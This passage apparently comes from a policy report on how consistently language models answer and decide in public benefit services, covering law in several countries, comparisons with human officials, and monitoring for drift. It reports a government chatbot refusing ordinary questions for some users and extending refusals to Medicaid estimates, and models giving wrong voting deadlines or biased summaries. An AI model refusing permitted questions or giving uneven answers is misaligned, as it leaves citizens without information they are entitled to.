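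The duty concerns process, so a public body can comply and still have a gap between groups. The court also accepted that the duty requires only reasonable steps. Paired tests are a fairly easy way to take such steps for a language model, because testers can send invented applications without seeing the training data. A claimant does not have to prove that the model discriminates, only that the body failed to investigate properly whether it does. In *Bridges*, the remedy was a declaration that the police had not complied.

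A random difference does not engage this duty unless it affects some groups more than others. The public body should investigate the advantage that more articulate people have, at least to find out whether it disadvantages disabled people or particular ethnic groups more than others.

### Equality in the EU and in Germany

EU law does have a general rule of equal treatment in Article 20 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and courts enforce it. Under the formula quoted in *Gallaher*, authorities must treat comparable situations alike unless a difference is "objectively justified". An applicant who shows that a comparable case got a different result can therefore ask the authority for a justification. Chance variation in the software's wording does not seem to be an objective justification, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided such a case.

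The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so it does not cover many national benefits. Article 41 requires good administration from the EU's own institutions, including fair handling and a duty to give reasons. The Court of Justice has applied similar general principles to national authorities when they act under EU law.

Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, language, social origin and property. This list is longer than the British one and open-ended, so it might cover some of the articulacy advantage, although it does not mention education or writing skill. For race, a separate directive covers social protection and splits the burden of proof much as the British Act does. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 employment case, women earned less on average under a pay system so opaque that nobody could tell why. The court held that the employer had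 to prove the system did not discriminate. A claimant could argue the same about a model that nobody can explain.

In Germany, an authority with discretion must also follow its established practice in similar cases unless it has an objective reason not to. German courts infer this rule from equality before the law, which is guaranteed in Article 3 of the constitution (the Basic Law). Lawyers call it the self-binding of the administration. The authority can change its practice for the future, but not for just one person.

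Random variation makes it difficult to say what an authority's practice is. If a model grants 96 of 100 identical applications, a refused applicant can point to a clear practice and ask why their case was an exception. If it grants 55, there is hardly a practice to rely on, but the applicant could argue that the authority misused its discretion by having no stable criterion. German administrative courts investigate the facts themselves, so the applicant needs to give them a good reason to examine the system, not complete statistical proof.

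For most German authorities, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits fully automated decisions only if a statute allows them and the authority has no discretion. A separate rule for social benefits permits automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A model may still prepare an official's decision. Berlin's 2020 anti-discrimination law goes further on the articulacy advantage. It prohibits the city's public bodies from discriminating on the basis of language or social status. If a claimant shows that discrimination is sufficiently likely, the authority has to refute it.

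### Automated decisions and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when it refuses a loan. The rule may therefore also cover a model's recommendation that an official signs, at least if the official nearly always follows the model.

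People affected by such a decision can ask how it came about. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is a positive control for a single person, and it assumes a stable system. If the system would have approved a refused request in 45 of 100 repeat runs, an honest explanation would have to include this.

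The UK has loosened its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if people can get information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties, but most of them do not apply yet. Annex III classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. According to *Recital 58*, this is because people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

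Article 15 of the Act comes closest to a direct rule on consistency. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This could well cover answers that change between runs or with the phrasing of a request, but the article sets no maximum disagreement rate. Public authorities will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it.

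These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July 2026, and they now apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A system launched the week before the December 2027 deadline could therefore gain more than two and a half years.

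The amended Act also lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Paired tests use invented applicants, so a tester should normally try them first.

Much depends on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples.

| Use of AI | Commission's view |
|---|---|
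| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Decides which applications for income support come first | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about a particular case | High-risk |
| Tells an official a fact, such as the applicant's age | Exempt if the official reviews it |
| Summarises medical reports for an official | Exempt if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports |
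| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Matches people with support services using anonymised data | Not covered |

The exemption for summaries is questionable. In Rickman's test of care records, one model's summaries of women's cases left out health problems that appeared in its summaries of men's cases that were otherwise identical. An official who reads the full records would notice the omissions, but many officials will use summaries to avoid reading the records.

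The Commission gives no example of a chatbot that tells citizens about benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably falls outside the category, because it does not evaluate anyone. But if it takes a parent's income and replies "you qualify", it comes close to evaluating eligibility, even if another system makes the official decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

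A citizen-facing chatbot must meet the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which generally require it to make clear that people are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date these rules start to apply.

### Intent and explanation in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws helps less than it might seem. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village asked a homeowner for a 33-foot strip of land before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked others for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her claim as a "class of one", which means that someone who belongs to no particular group can sue if the government intentionally and without a rational basis treats them differently from others in a similar situation.

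A random difference fails this test because nobody intends it. The claim is weaker still when the decision is discretionary. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the court ruled out class-of-one claims by public employees. It gave the example of a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many. That driver has no equal protection claim, even if the officer had no particular reason for choosing them. Lower courts disagree about how far this extends beyond employment, but a discretionary hardship payment is rather like the speeding ticket.

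A gap between groups also does not by itself establish a constitutional violation. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, claimants have had to prove a discriminatory purpose, and showing that officials knew of the gap and carried on is not enough. Courts have not yet decided whether an agency could be found to have such a purpose because its model answers differently depending on a person's name. Writing ability is not a protected category, so an agency would need only a rational basis for a system that favoured articulate applicants.

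Federal agencies face a stricter test under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" actions. In *Westar Energy v. FERC*, a federal appeals court held in 2007 that an agency must treat like cases alike or point to a relevant distinction. The challenger has to identify the similar case, but the agency must then defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, so an explanation that a model writes afterwards would not help. An agency may choose between reasonable policies, but it must still explain why it granted one hardship payment and refused another on the same facts. This duty to explain is probably the best American argument against random differences, although nobody seems to have tested it on a language model. State agencies are subject to state law, which varies.

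Benefit recipients can also rely on due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Repeat tests offer useful evidence of that risk. If there are two possible decisions and only one is right, one of any two conflicting answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. A claimant can therefore use a disagreement rate of 4% to show that at least 2% of decisions are wrong, without knowing which answers are right. Courts have found before that automated systems violated due process. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled against an unreliable formula for disabled people's care budgets in Idaho.

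Due process also offers the best argument about the articulacy advantage. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments. The Supreme Court held that written submissions were not enough, partly because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. A model that judges people only by their written messages raises the same problem. But the ruling concerned people who already received a benefit, and new applicants have weaker rights.

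In the United States, claims based on disparate impact (unequal effects without intent) have become harder to bring. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue under the Title VI regulations on disparate impact, leaving enforcement to the government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations. Some state laws still allow disparate-impact claims. Illinois, for example, lets people sue state and local bodies over methods that have a discriminatory effect by race or gender.

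An agency that finds a gap between groups should be careful about how it closes that gap. Rozado points out that enforcing equal results between groups can mean treating similar individuals differently. In the United States, adding points for applicants of one race would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Withholding names from the model is much safer.

### Reasons and practice in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court has come closer than Britain's to recognising a right to consistency. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), it said that people can generally expect like cases to have like results, and that outcomes should not depend merely on who decides. An outcome that depends on a random number seems even harder to defend. But the court declined to make inconsistency a separate ground of review. Courts judge whether a decision is reasonable mainly by reading the reasons for it.

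The applicant has to show that the decision is unreasonable, but the decision maker must explain any departure from a longstanding practice. Discretion widens the range of reasonable outcomes without removing this duty. A language model can write plausible reasons for either result, so each of two conflicting decisions might look reasonable on its own. To show the conflict, the applicant needs the other decisions or repeat runs of the model.

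A decision made with the help of software may survive a legal challenge if a human official signed it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a visa applicant objected to immigration officers' use of processing software called Chinook. The Federal Court found that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and upheld it. Chinook was not a language model, and the result might differ if evidence showed that officers simply adopted what a model wrote.

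A gap in how a system treats different groups can breach section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Fraser v. Canada* in 2020 that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects, and that statistics can help to prove it. The claimant must show that the system contributes to a disproportionate effect on a protected group and worsens that group's disadvantage. The government can then try to justify the breach. The Canadian Charter does not list education or social class as protected grounds, but Quebec's human rights charter covers language and "social condition", and the latter may protect some people who write badly because they are poor.

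The federal government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds duties that apply before any dispute arises. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, but it does not bind the provinces. Departments must publish an assessment of the system's impact, test it for unintended bias before launch, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. The requirements are stricter for systems with a greater impact. The directive is government policy, not a statute, so a citizen probably can't win a case merely by showing that a department ignored it.

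### When a chatbot's answer has legal effect

In all these countries, information from a chatbot is normally not a decision. German law defines an administrative decision as a measure that regulates an individual case, which a general explanation of the rules does not do. US courts review final agency action, which completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a port authority's bulletins were not reviewable because they changed nobody's rights. Even a message that looks like a decision may not be one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian case, a computer-generated letter appeared to accept a reduced payment, but most of the judges held that no official had decided to accept it.

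The citizen can sometimes hold the authority to what the chatbot said. In the UK, a legitimate expectation traditionally requires a statement that is "clear, unambiguous, and devoid of relevant qualification", a phrase the UK Supreme Court repeats from earlier cases. A notice that answers may contain mistakes is a qualification, and someone who left out a material fact has a weak claim. Even a clear statement will not normally override an income limit set by statute.

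American law is harsher. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an outdated rule, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. A parent whose chatbot leaves out the income limit would be in much the same position.

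The law offers more help to some people whom wrong information kept from applying at all. US social security law can treat them as having applied earlier if an "officer or employee" of the agency misinformed them, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one. German social courts have developed a broader remedy. If an authority's wrong advice made someone miss a benefit, the authority may have to treat them as if it had advised them correctly, for instance by accepting a late application. This remedy could fit chatbots well, since the authority chose to give its advice through one.

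Compensation is another possibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and public bodies often have defences that companies lack.

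Equality law is the main exception to this. The British Equality Act covers the provision of services, so a chatbot that gives one ethnic group worse information can discriminate even if it makes no decisions. The public sector equality duty also applies to such a chatbot. A gap between groups in the answers of a purely informational chatbot can therefore be unlawful in the UK, even where a random difference would give the citizen no remedy.

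### The three findings against the legal tests

| Legal test | Random difference | Group gap | Articulacy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: rationality and legitimate expectation | Settled: no separate right to equal treatment. Untested: whether a decision by sampling is irrational | Untested for language models | Untested |
| UK: Equality Act discrimination | Settled: not covered unless it disadvantages a protected group | Settled: unexplained gaps can count. Untested: very small gaps, reactions to names | Settled: writing skill is not protected. Untested: claims based on dyslexia or language |
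| UK: public sector equality duty | Settled: no duty unless it affects groups differently | Settled: the body must investigate, even in a trial | Untested: how far it must look for links to protected groups |
| EU: Charter | Settled: differences need an objective reason, where EU law applies. Untested: whether chance can be one | Settled: race and sex are protected | Untested: whether language or social origin covers it |
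| Germany: an authority's own practice | Settled: departures need a reason. Untested: what a model's practice is | Settled: the Basic Law forbids unequal treatment because of race or sex | Untested |
| EU: GDPR | Untested: how to explain a chance result | Settled: a right to an explanation. Untested: whether it must reveal a gap | Untested |
| EU: AI Act, benefit systems from December 2027 | Untested: how much variation Article 15 allows | Settled: providers must check their data for bias | Untested |
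| US: equal protection | Settled: no claim without intent | Settled: a gap alone is not enough. Untested: whether a model's reaction to a name shows intent | Settled: a rational basis is enough |
| US: arbitrary-and-capricious review | Settled: unexplained differences are unlawful. Untested: sampling | Untested for language models | Untested |
| US: due process | Untested: how much disagreement is too much | Untested | Settled: writing alone is not enough before welfare ends. Untested: models that read applications |
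| Canada: reasonableness under *Vavilov* | Settled: departures from longstanding practice need reasons. Untested: sampling | Untested for language models | Untested |
| Canada: section 15 of the Charter | Settled: not covered unless it disadvantages a protected group | Settled: no intent needed. Untested: very small gaps | Untested: links to protected groups |

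## Comparing the model with human officials

Officials also decide equivalent cases differently, so a public body may argue that a model's variation is acceptable if it is no greater than the officials'. This argument should be taken seriously, because banning the model does a citizen little good if a less consistent official then decides the case. But most published figures about officials don't show how often two of them would disagree about the same person.

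### How much officials differ

Some of the widest gaps are in US immigration courts. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by the nonprofit data project TRAC, compares judges over six years. In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York, the highest and lowest rates were 92.4% and 2.6%.

These judges heard different cases, and some had more applicants who were in detention or had no lawyer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to allow for such differences. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimates that a representative applicant's chance of success varied by 47 percentage points between judges, or by 57 points if the applicant first sought asylum in court. If two judges differed by 47 points on identical cases, they would disagree on at least 47% of them. However, GAO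 had no data on the merits of each application, so the true gap could be smaller.

The human baseline also changes over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in only 5.5% of cases in June 2026, after the Trump administration had replaced much of the bench. At that rate, two randomly chosen judges could disagree on at most about 10% of cases (2 × 0.055 × 0.945). At the August 2024 rate of 38.2%, the limit was 47%. Judges can therefore become more consistent simply by refusing nearly everyone.

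Decisions on disability benefits show similar gaps. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimates that the approval rate for a typical appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges. Officials told GAO that this was not surprising, given how complex the appeals are and how much discretion judges have.

Swiss researchers have better evidence, because they had several experts judge the same person. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019), four psychiatrists rated how much each benefit claimant could still work, from 0% to 100%. One interviewed the claimant and the other three watched the recording. In the first study, with 30 claimants, 61.6% of pairs of ratings were within 25 points of each other. In the second, with 40 claimants and better-trained psychiatrists, 73.6% were. Half of the judges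 and lawyers in an earlier survey would accept a difference of at most 15 points.

*The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker example. Psychiatrists assessed the same hypothetical claimant with depression, using identical records and a staged interview. Eight found no loss of work capacity, ten a partial loss and four a total loss. Two of these 22 psychiatrists picked at random would disagree 66% of the time.

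There is hardly any such evidence for everyday enquiries. CORDIS's *Ensuring fairness in AI-powered public services* describes an EU-funded project that is only now studying bias in officials' conversations with citizens, although Germany alone has at least 130 million such encounters a year.

### Canada's tax call centres

Auditors have at least measured how accurately officials answer enquiries. Between February and May 2025, Canadian auditors made 167 calls to the tax authority's contact centres and asked general tax questions. They also checked a sample of recorded real calls. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives these shares of accurate answers.

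| Calls to human agents | Personal tax | Benefits | Business tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The agency's own figure is higher. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Tax Tip* (2026) reports that agents gave accurate information 92% of the time in a review of more than 100,000 recordings. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since only about 20% of real calls are general enquiries and many of the rest are about problems with online accounts. The agency's reviewers also missed errors. They marked one call as accurate after checking a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong.

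A chatbot with 90% accuracy could look five times as accurate as Canada's agents or slightly less accurate, depending on which figure for the agents the public body uses.

The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, which got two right, or 33%. The agents averaged 42% across the three subjects, so they did better than Charlie on a similar mix of questions. Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that Charlie's 33% was a little better than agents' results on personal tax, according to Castanet's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff*, but only two of Charlie's six questions were about personal tax. Six questions are also far too few for a reliable comparison, because a chatbot with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78% could plausibly get two of them right.

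At the time, Charlie gave answers from prepared scripts, according to Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, so it was not a language model. Other publicly available AI tools got five of the six questions right. This is promising, but with so few questions their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

None of these figures measures consistency, since agents who are right 56% of the time might all make the same mistakes or different ones.

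### Experts and models on the same disability cases

Polish disability boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care or help because they have great difficulty living independently. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) put this question to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The cases were fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and dyslexia. Each expert judged ten cases. Each model judged two versions of every case, which differed in the order of the information or the facial expression in a photograph, and repeated the task three times.

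On average, physicians gave 3.67 yes answers, psychologists 5.35 and models 3.57. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions are much like those of physicians. Interviews suggested that psychologists differed because most of them included communication and relationships in "basic life needs", while most physicians and most models treated the term as covering things like eating and dressing. Polish boards include both professions, so replacing a board with a model could remove the psychologists' broader view, which helps some claimants.

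The counts may not be comparable, though. An expert judged ten cases but each model run covered 20, and the paper does not mention halving the models' totals. If the researchers didn't halve them, only 18% of the models' answers were yes, about half the physicians' rate.

The "inconsistency" in the title means that ratings of how well people functioned did not predict decisions about their care, among either experts or models, rather than that raters disagreed with each other. This analysis seems to compare each rater's overall ratings with how many times they said yes. If so, a psychologist who said yes to exactly the five people who functioned worst could still look inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how often a model changed its answer between runs or how often two experts disagreed about a case, so it can't show whether models are more consistent than people.

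The samples were small, as the researchers acknowledge. The statistics also treat 21 runs of seven models as if they were 21 separate assessors.

### What a fair comparison needs

A public body can make a better comparison with its own files. It could have two officials independently decide each of 200 anonymised applications for hardship payments, and run the model twice on the same applications. The officials and the model would get the same documents and options. A disagreement rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

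Two runs of the model are better compared with two officials deciding the same file than with one official deciding it twice, because citizens can't choose which official or which run they get. If an official will check the model's recommendations in practice, the test should include that check.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) shows why the repeat runs matter. The study used a model to extract legal issues and references from court judgments, then compared two runs with each other in the same way as it compared two human annotators. For the references, the two runs differed from each other about as much as the model differed from the annotators. With only one run, this chance variation would have looked like a consistent difference between the model and the annotators.

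The approval rate also affects the comparison. Suppose officials approve half of all applications and disagree on 20%, while the model approves 10% and disagrees on 12%. The model's disagreement rate is lower but closer to chance. Random decisions at those approval rates would disagree 50% and 18% of the time, so the officials' rate is 40% of the chance level and the model's is 67%.

Evaluators should also score agreement separately from correctness. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), the small model Qwen-3.5-4B answered each of 30 questions about contracts 12 times. It was right every time on 17 and gave the same wrong answer every time on two.

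### Like cases, scale and lotteries

The moral objection to variation, that like cases should be treated alike, applies to officials as much as to models. Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues (2025), in *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery*, distinguish this principle from equity, which means treating different cases differently to achieve equal outcomes. An official's discretion can serve equity or produce bias, so some variation between officials may be worth keeping. An official who gives more time to a claimant who struggles to read the form is responding to a real difference, which random variation in a model's answers cannot do.

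The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not by itself wrong anyone. Their main examples are employers and lenders, who have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. An employer who hires only people who like puns is foolish, but rejected applicants can try elsewhere. The moral problem begins when many employers use the same system, or systems trained on similar data, because the same person may then lose every opportunity.

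Their tolerance of single arbitrary decisions is hard to apply to public bodies, which have to serve aims set by law. Their worry about scale applies very well, since a parent can't go to another government for Tax-Free Childcare. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of eligible people at random, and everyone they refuse asks for a second decision. Only 1% of eligible people would be refused twice. If a model always refuses the same 10% and also handles the reviews, all of that 10% would be refused twice.

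Using a different model for the review may not help much. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed about legal interpretation much more than models did, even when the models came from different families. Agreement between models is good for consistency, but it makes a second model a less independent check.

Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random among several models of about equal accuracy, so that no single model's mistakes exclude someone everywhere. For a public body, a review by an official seems better, because random errors give a chance of a better answer only to people who know to ask again.

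Deciding by chance can be fair in itself when claims are equal and there is not enough for everyone. If ten households have equally strong claims to one flat, a lottery gives each the same chance, whereas any ranking would rest on an invented difference between them. In the homelessness-services study, where a model's two rankings barely matched, an open draw among households with similar needs might have been fairer.

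A model's run-to-run variation differs from such a lottery because nobody chose it or announced it, and applicants' chances may depend on their wording or their name. Tax-Free Childcare also isn't scarce, so there is no need to draw lots between two eligible parents. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) likens leading models to James Shull, a judge who settled a hard custody case with a coin toss, and cites a scholar who ranks this among the worst kinds of judicial misconduct. The models may be less fair than a coin toss, which gives both parents the same chance.

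### Testing and responsibility

A model is much easier to test and correct than an official. A tester can send it the same application thousands of times, and a single change can fix or introduce an error for every later applicant. Correcting officials is slower. In one year, the Canada Revenue Agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls, but this led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour per agent.

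An official can be asked how she assessed the evidence and can face consequences for ignoring it. A model can also produce reasons when asked, but they may not describe what led to its answer. The model can't be held responsible for that answer, so the public body must take responsibility.

Accountability for human officials can be weak in practice too. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the Canada Revenue Agency did nothing to correct wrong information a caller had received, even after its own reviewers spotted the error. According to the Canadian news site Western Standard, the agency's commissioner has maintained that it is not liable when taxpayers lose money because of its staff's wrong answers.

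### When a human baseline justifies using a model

The comparison with officials is a good argument for using a model when officials would otherwise decide the same cases, the rule calls for judgement, and a fair test shows that the model makes fewer errors and that its gaps between groups are no larger. Disability assessment could meet these conditions. If 80% of pairs of a model's ratings were within 25 points of each other, the model would be more consistent than the trained Swiss psychiatrists. Most of the judges and lawyers in the survey would still not accept that level of consistency, so the public body would have reason to keep improving the model.

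Inconsistency among human officials does not excuse inconsistency in a model when the rule has one right answer. Asylum judges' disagreements do not justify a chatbot giving two parents different answers about the same income limit, because ordinary software can apply the limit identically every time. The model should have to outperform the best practical alternative, which may be such software rather than an official or another model.

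Inconsistency among human officials also can't excuse a gap between groups in a model's answers, since discrimination by officials is unlawful too. Nor does it fully excuse random variation in discretionary decisions, since choosing at random is hardly exercising discretion. If a model keeps making the same mistake about the same people, its good average performance compared with officials does little to help them unless someone else can review their cases.

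## Keeping answers consistent once the service is running

A service that passes its consistency tests before launch may fail them a month later, because the model, the instructions and the guidance can all change. The tests may also have missed problems if testers sent questions straight to the model instead of through the chatbot that citizens use.

### Testing the channel citizens use

Researchers usually access a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send thousands of requests automatically. But citizens use a website or app, where the operator may add its own instructions, filters and searches.

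This difference led to a dispute shortly before the US midterm elections. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that IFPG had used an API for part of the research, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal study.

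Both may be partly right. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes Claude's safeguards, which include a banner directing voters to an outside information service. The banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer below it, but a voter who clicks on it may find the right one, which a comparison of the answers alone would miss.

The best general evidence suggests that chatbots are less accurate and less consistent than API tests indicate. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each through the API and the public chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average through the public interface. Two runs of the same question gave one right and one wrong answer 5.2% of the time through the public interface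 and 3.1% of the time through the API. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the figures were 9.1% and 3.5%.

This does not settle the election dispute, because Wang and colleagues turned off web search where they could, and a search might have corrected some outdated deadlines. The companies also don't disclose whether both channels run the same version of a model, so different versions may explain part of the gap.

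When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests, repeat runs became about as inconsistent as on the public interface, but the accuracy gap hardly changed.

The channel can also affect whether a chatbot asks for missing facts. In *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3 asked for more information in 76% of answers to health questions on ChatGPT and 54% through the API. GPT-5.4 did so in 52% on ChatGPT and 77% through the API. A tester's correction factor for one model may therefore be wrong for the next. The medical content of the answers differed much less between channels than their form did.

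Some reported differences depend heavily on the grader. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT's web version and the API answered 100 sensitive statements. With Claude Haiku as grader, the web version was more restrictive on 78 statements and the API on five. With human graders, the figures were three and one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Unlike these researchers, a public body runs the service itself, so it can build a test interface that sends each question through the same search, filters and memory as a citizen's question. It should then send a few hundred of the same questions through the real app, from ordinary accounts, to check that the results match.

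### America.gov's first two days

America.gov, the US government's chatbot, shows how hard it is for outsiders to explain a change in a chatbot's answers. It launched on 29 September 2026 and at first answered questions about the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump's claims. A day later, it told some users that it did not provide political commentary.

The change may have started sooner. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the chatbot began refusing such questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. It also refused only some users. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 the next morning, while the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By that afternoon, it was answering Lotz again.

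The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* treats this as deliberate. The refusals were worded very similarly, which suggests an instruction. But a former government technology official told Lotz that such questions may be close to the model's limit for political content, so whether it answers could depend on chance. The service also uses two models, Gemini and Grok, which may treat the same question differently, and it can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Stored answers could explain why two people got different replies at the same moment, but not a difference that lasted overnight. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

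The refusals also affected a question about public services. On the first day, the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance under a new law. The next day, it declined to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Overly broad refusals could do more harm from early 2027, when the government plans to let people complete applications through the site.

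### Policy change and drift

The service's answers can change because someone decided they should, which is a policy change, or without anyone deciding it, which is drift. Staff at the public body should be able to tell which has happened within minutes by checking a log of changes.

| What changed | Right answer | What the public body should do |
|---|---|---|
| The law, such as a new income limit | Changes on a known date | Update the guidance, stored answers and test set for that date |
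| The body's policy on what to answer | Changes if the policy is lawful | Record who decided and why, publish it, apply it to everyone at once |
| The provider's model | Stays the same | Replay the test set, and go back to the old version if it fails |
| The search or its documents | Stays the same | Find the pages that are missing or newly included, and repair the search |

A deliberate policy change can also cause drift. If officials decide that the chatbot should not discuss past elections and it also stops explaining Medicaid, the loss of the Medicaid answers is an error. The test set should therefore include harmless questions close to any forbidden subject.

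*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) concludes that providers' undisclosed changes to models are widespread, even for open models. The researchers checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded its probabilities, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. When the researchers asked two providers about suspected changes, neither would give details.

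This method needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares samples of text from two dates and tests whether both could come from the same model. Either method can give an early warning, but neither shows whether citizens are getting worse answers.

### Records needed to reproduce an answer

To reproduce an answer, a reviewer needs the citizen's message, the answer itself and everything else that affected it.

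| Record | What to save | How to limit the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name, provider and any version code | No personal data |
| Instructions | The full text in force | Save each version once and refer to it by number |
| Retrieved documents | The passages, in the order the model received them | Save each version once and refer to it by number |
| Stored user data | The notes and account data that entered the prompt | Leave out the rest of the user's history |
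| Settings | Effort, temperature and seed if available, search and other tools | No personal data |
| Time | Date, time and time zone | Needed to match the answer to changes |

The record should also show whether the answer was newly written or came from storage, and whether a filter changed or blocked it.

Privacy is usually a harder problem than storage when keeping records of requests. At 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, per request, a million full requests take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But messages about benefits contain details of health, income and family. The public body can encrypt them, keep names in a separate file and restrict who may link the two. For decisions, it makes sense to keep the record until the time for review and appeal has passed. For general questions, a much shorter period may be enough, but once the record is deleted, the public body can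 no longer find and warn the people who got a wrong answer.

Legal duties to keep records don't cover every chat. Under US National Archives guidance, using AI does not in itself create a federal record, though inputs and outputs may qualify if they influence an agency's wider work (GovExec, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). An agency that wants to replay answers should therefore set its own rule for keeping chats.

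### A monthly replay

Each month, the public body can send the same test set through the live service and compare the results with those at launch. Every question needs explicit dates, because the right answer to a question about "this tax year" could change between March and May without any drift in the service.

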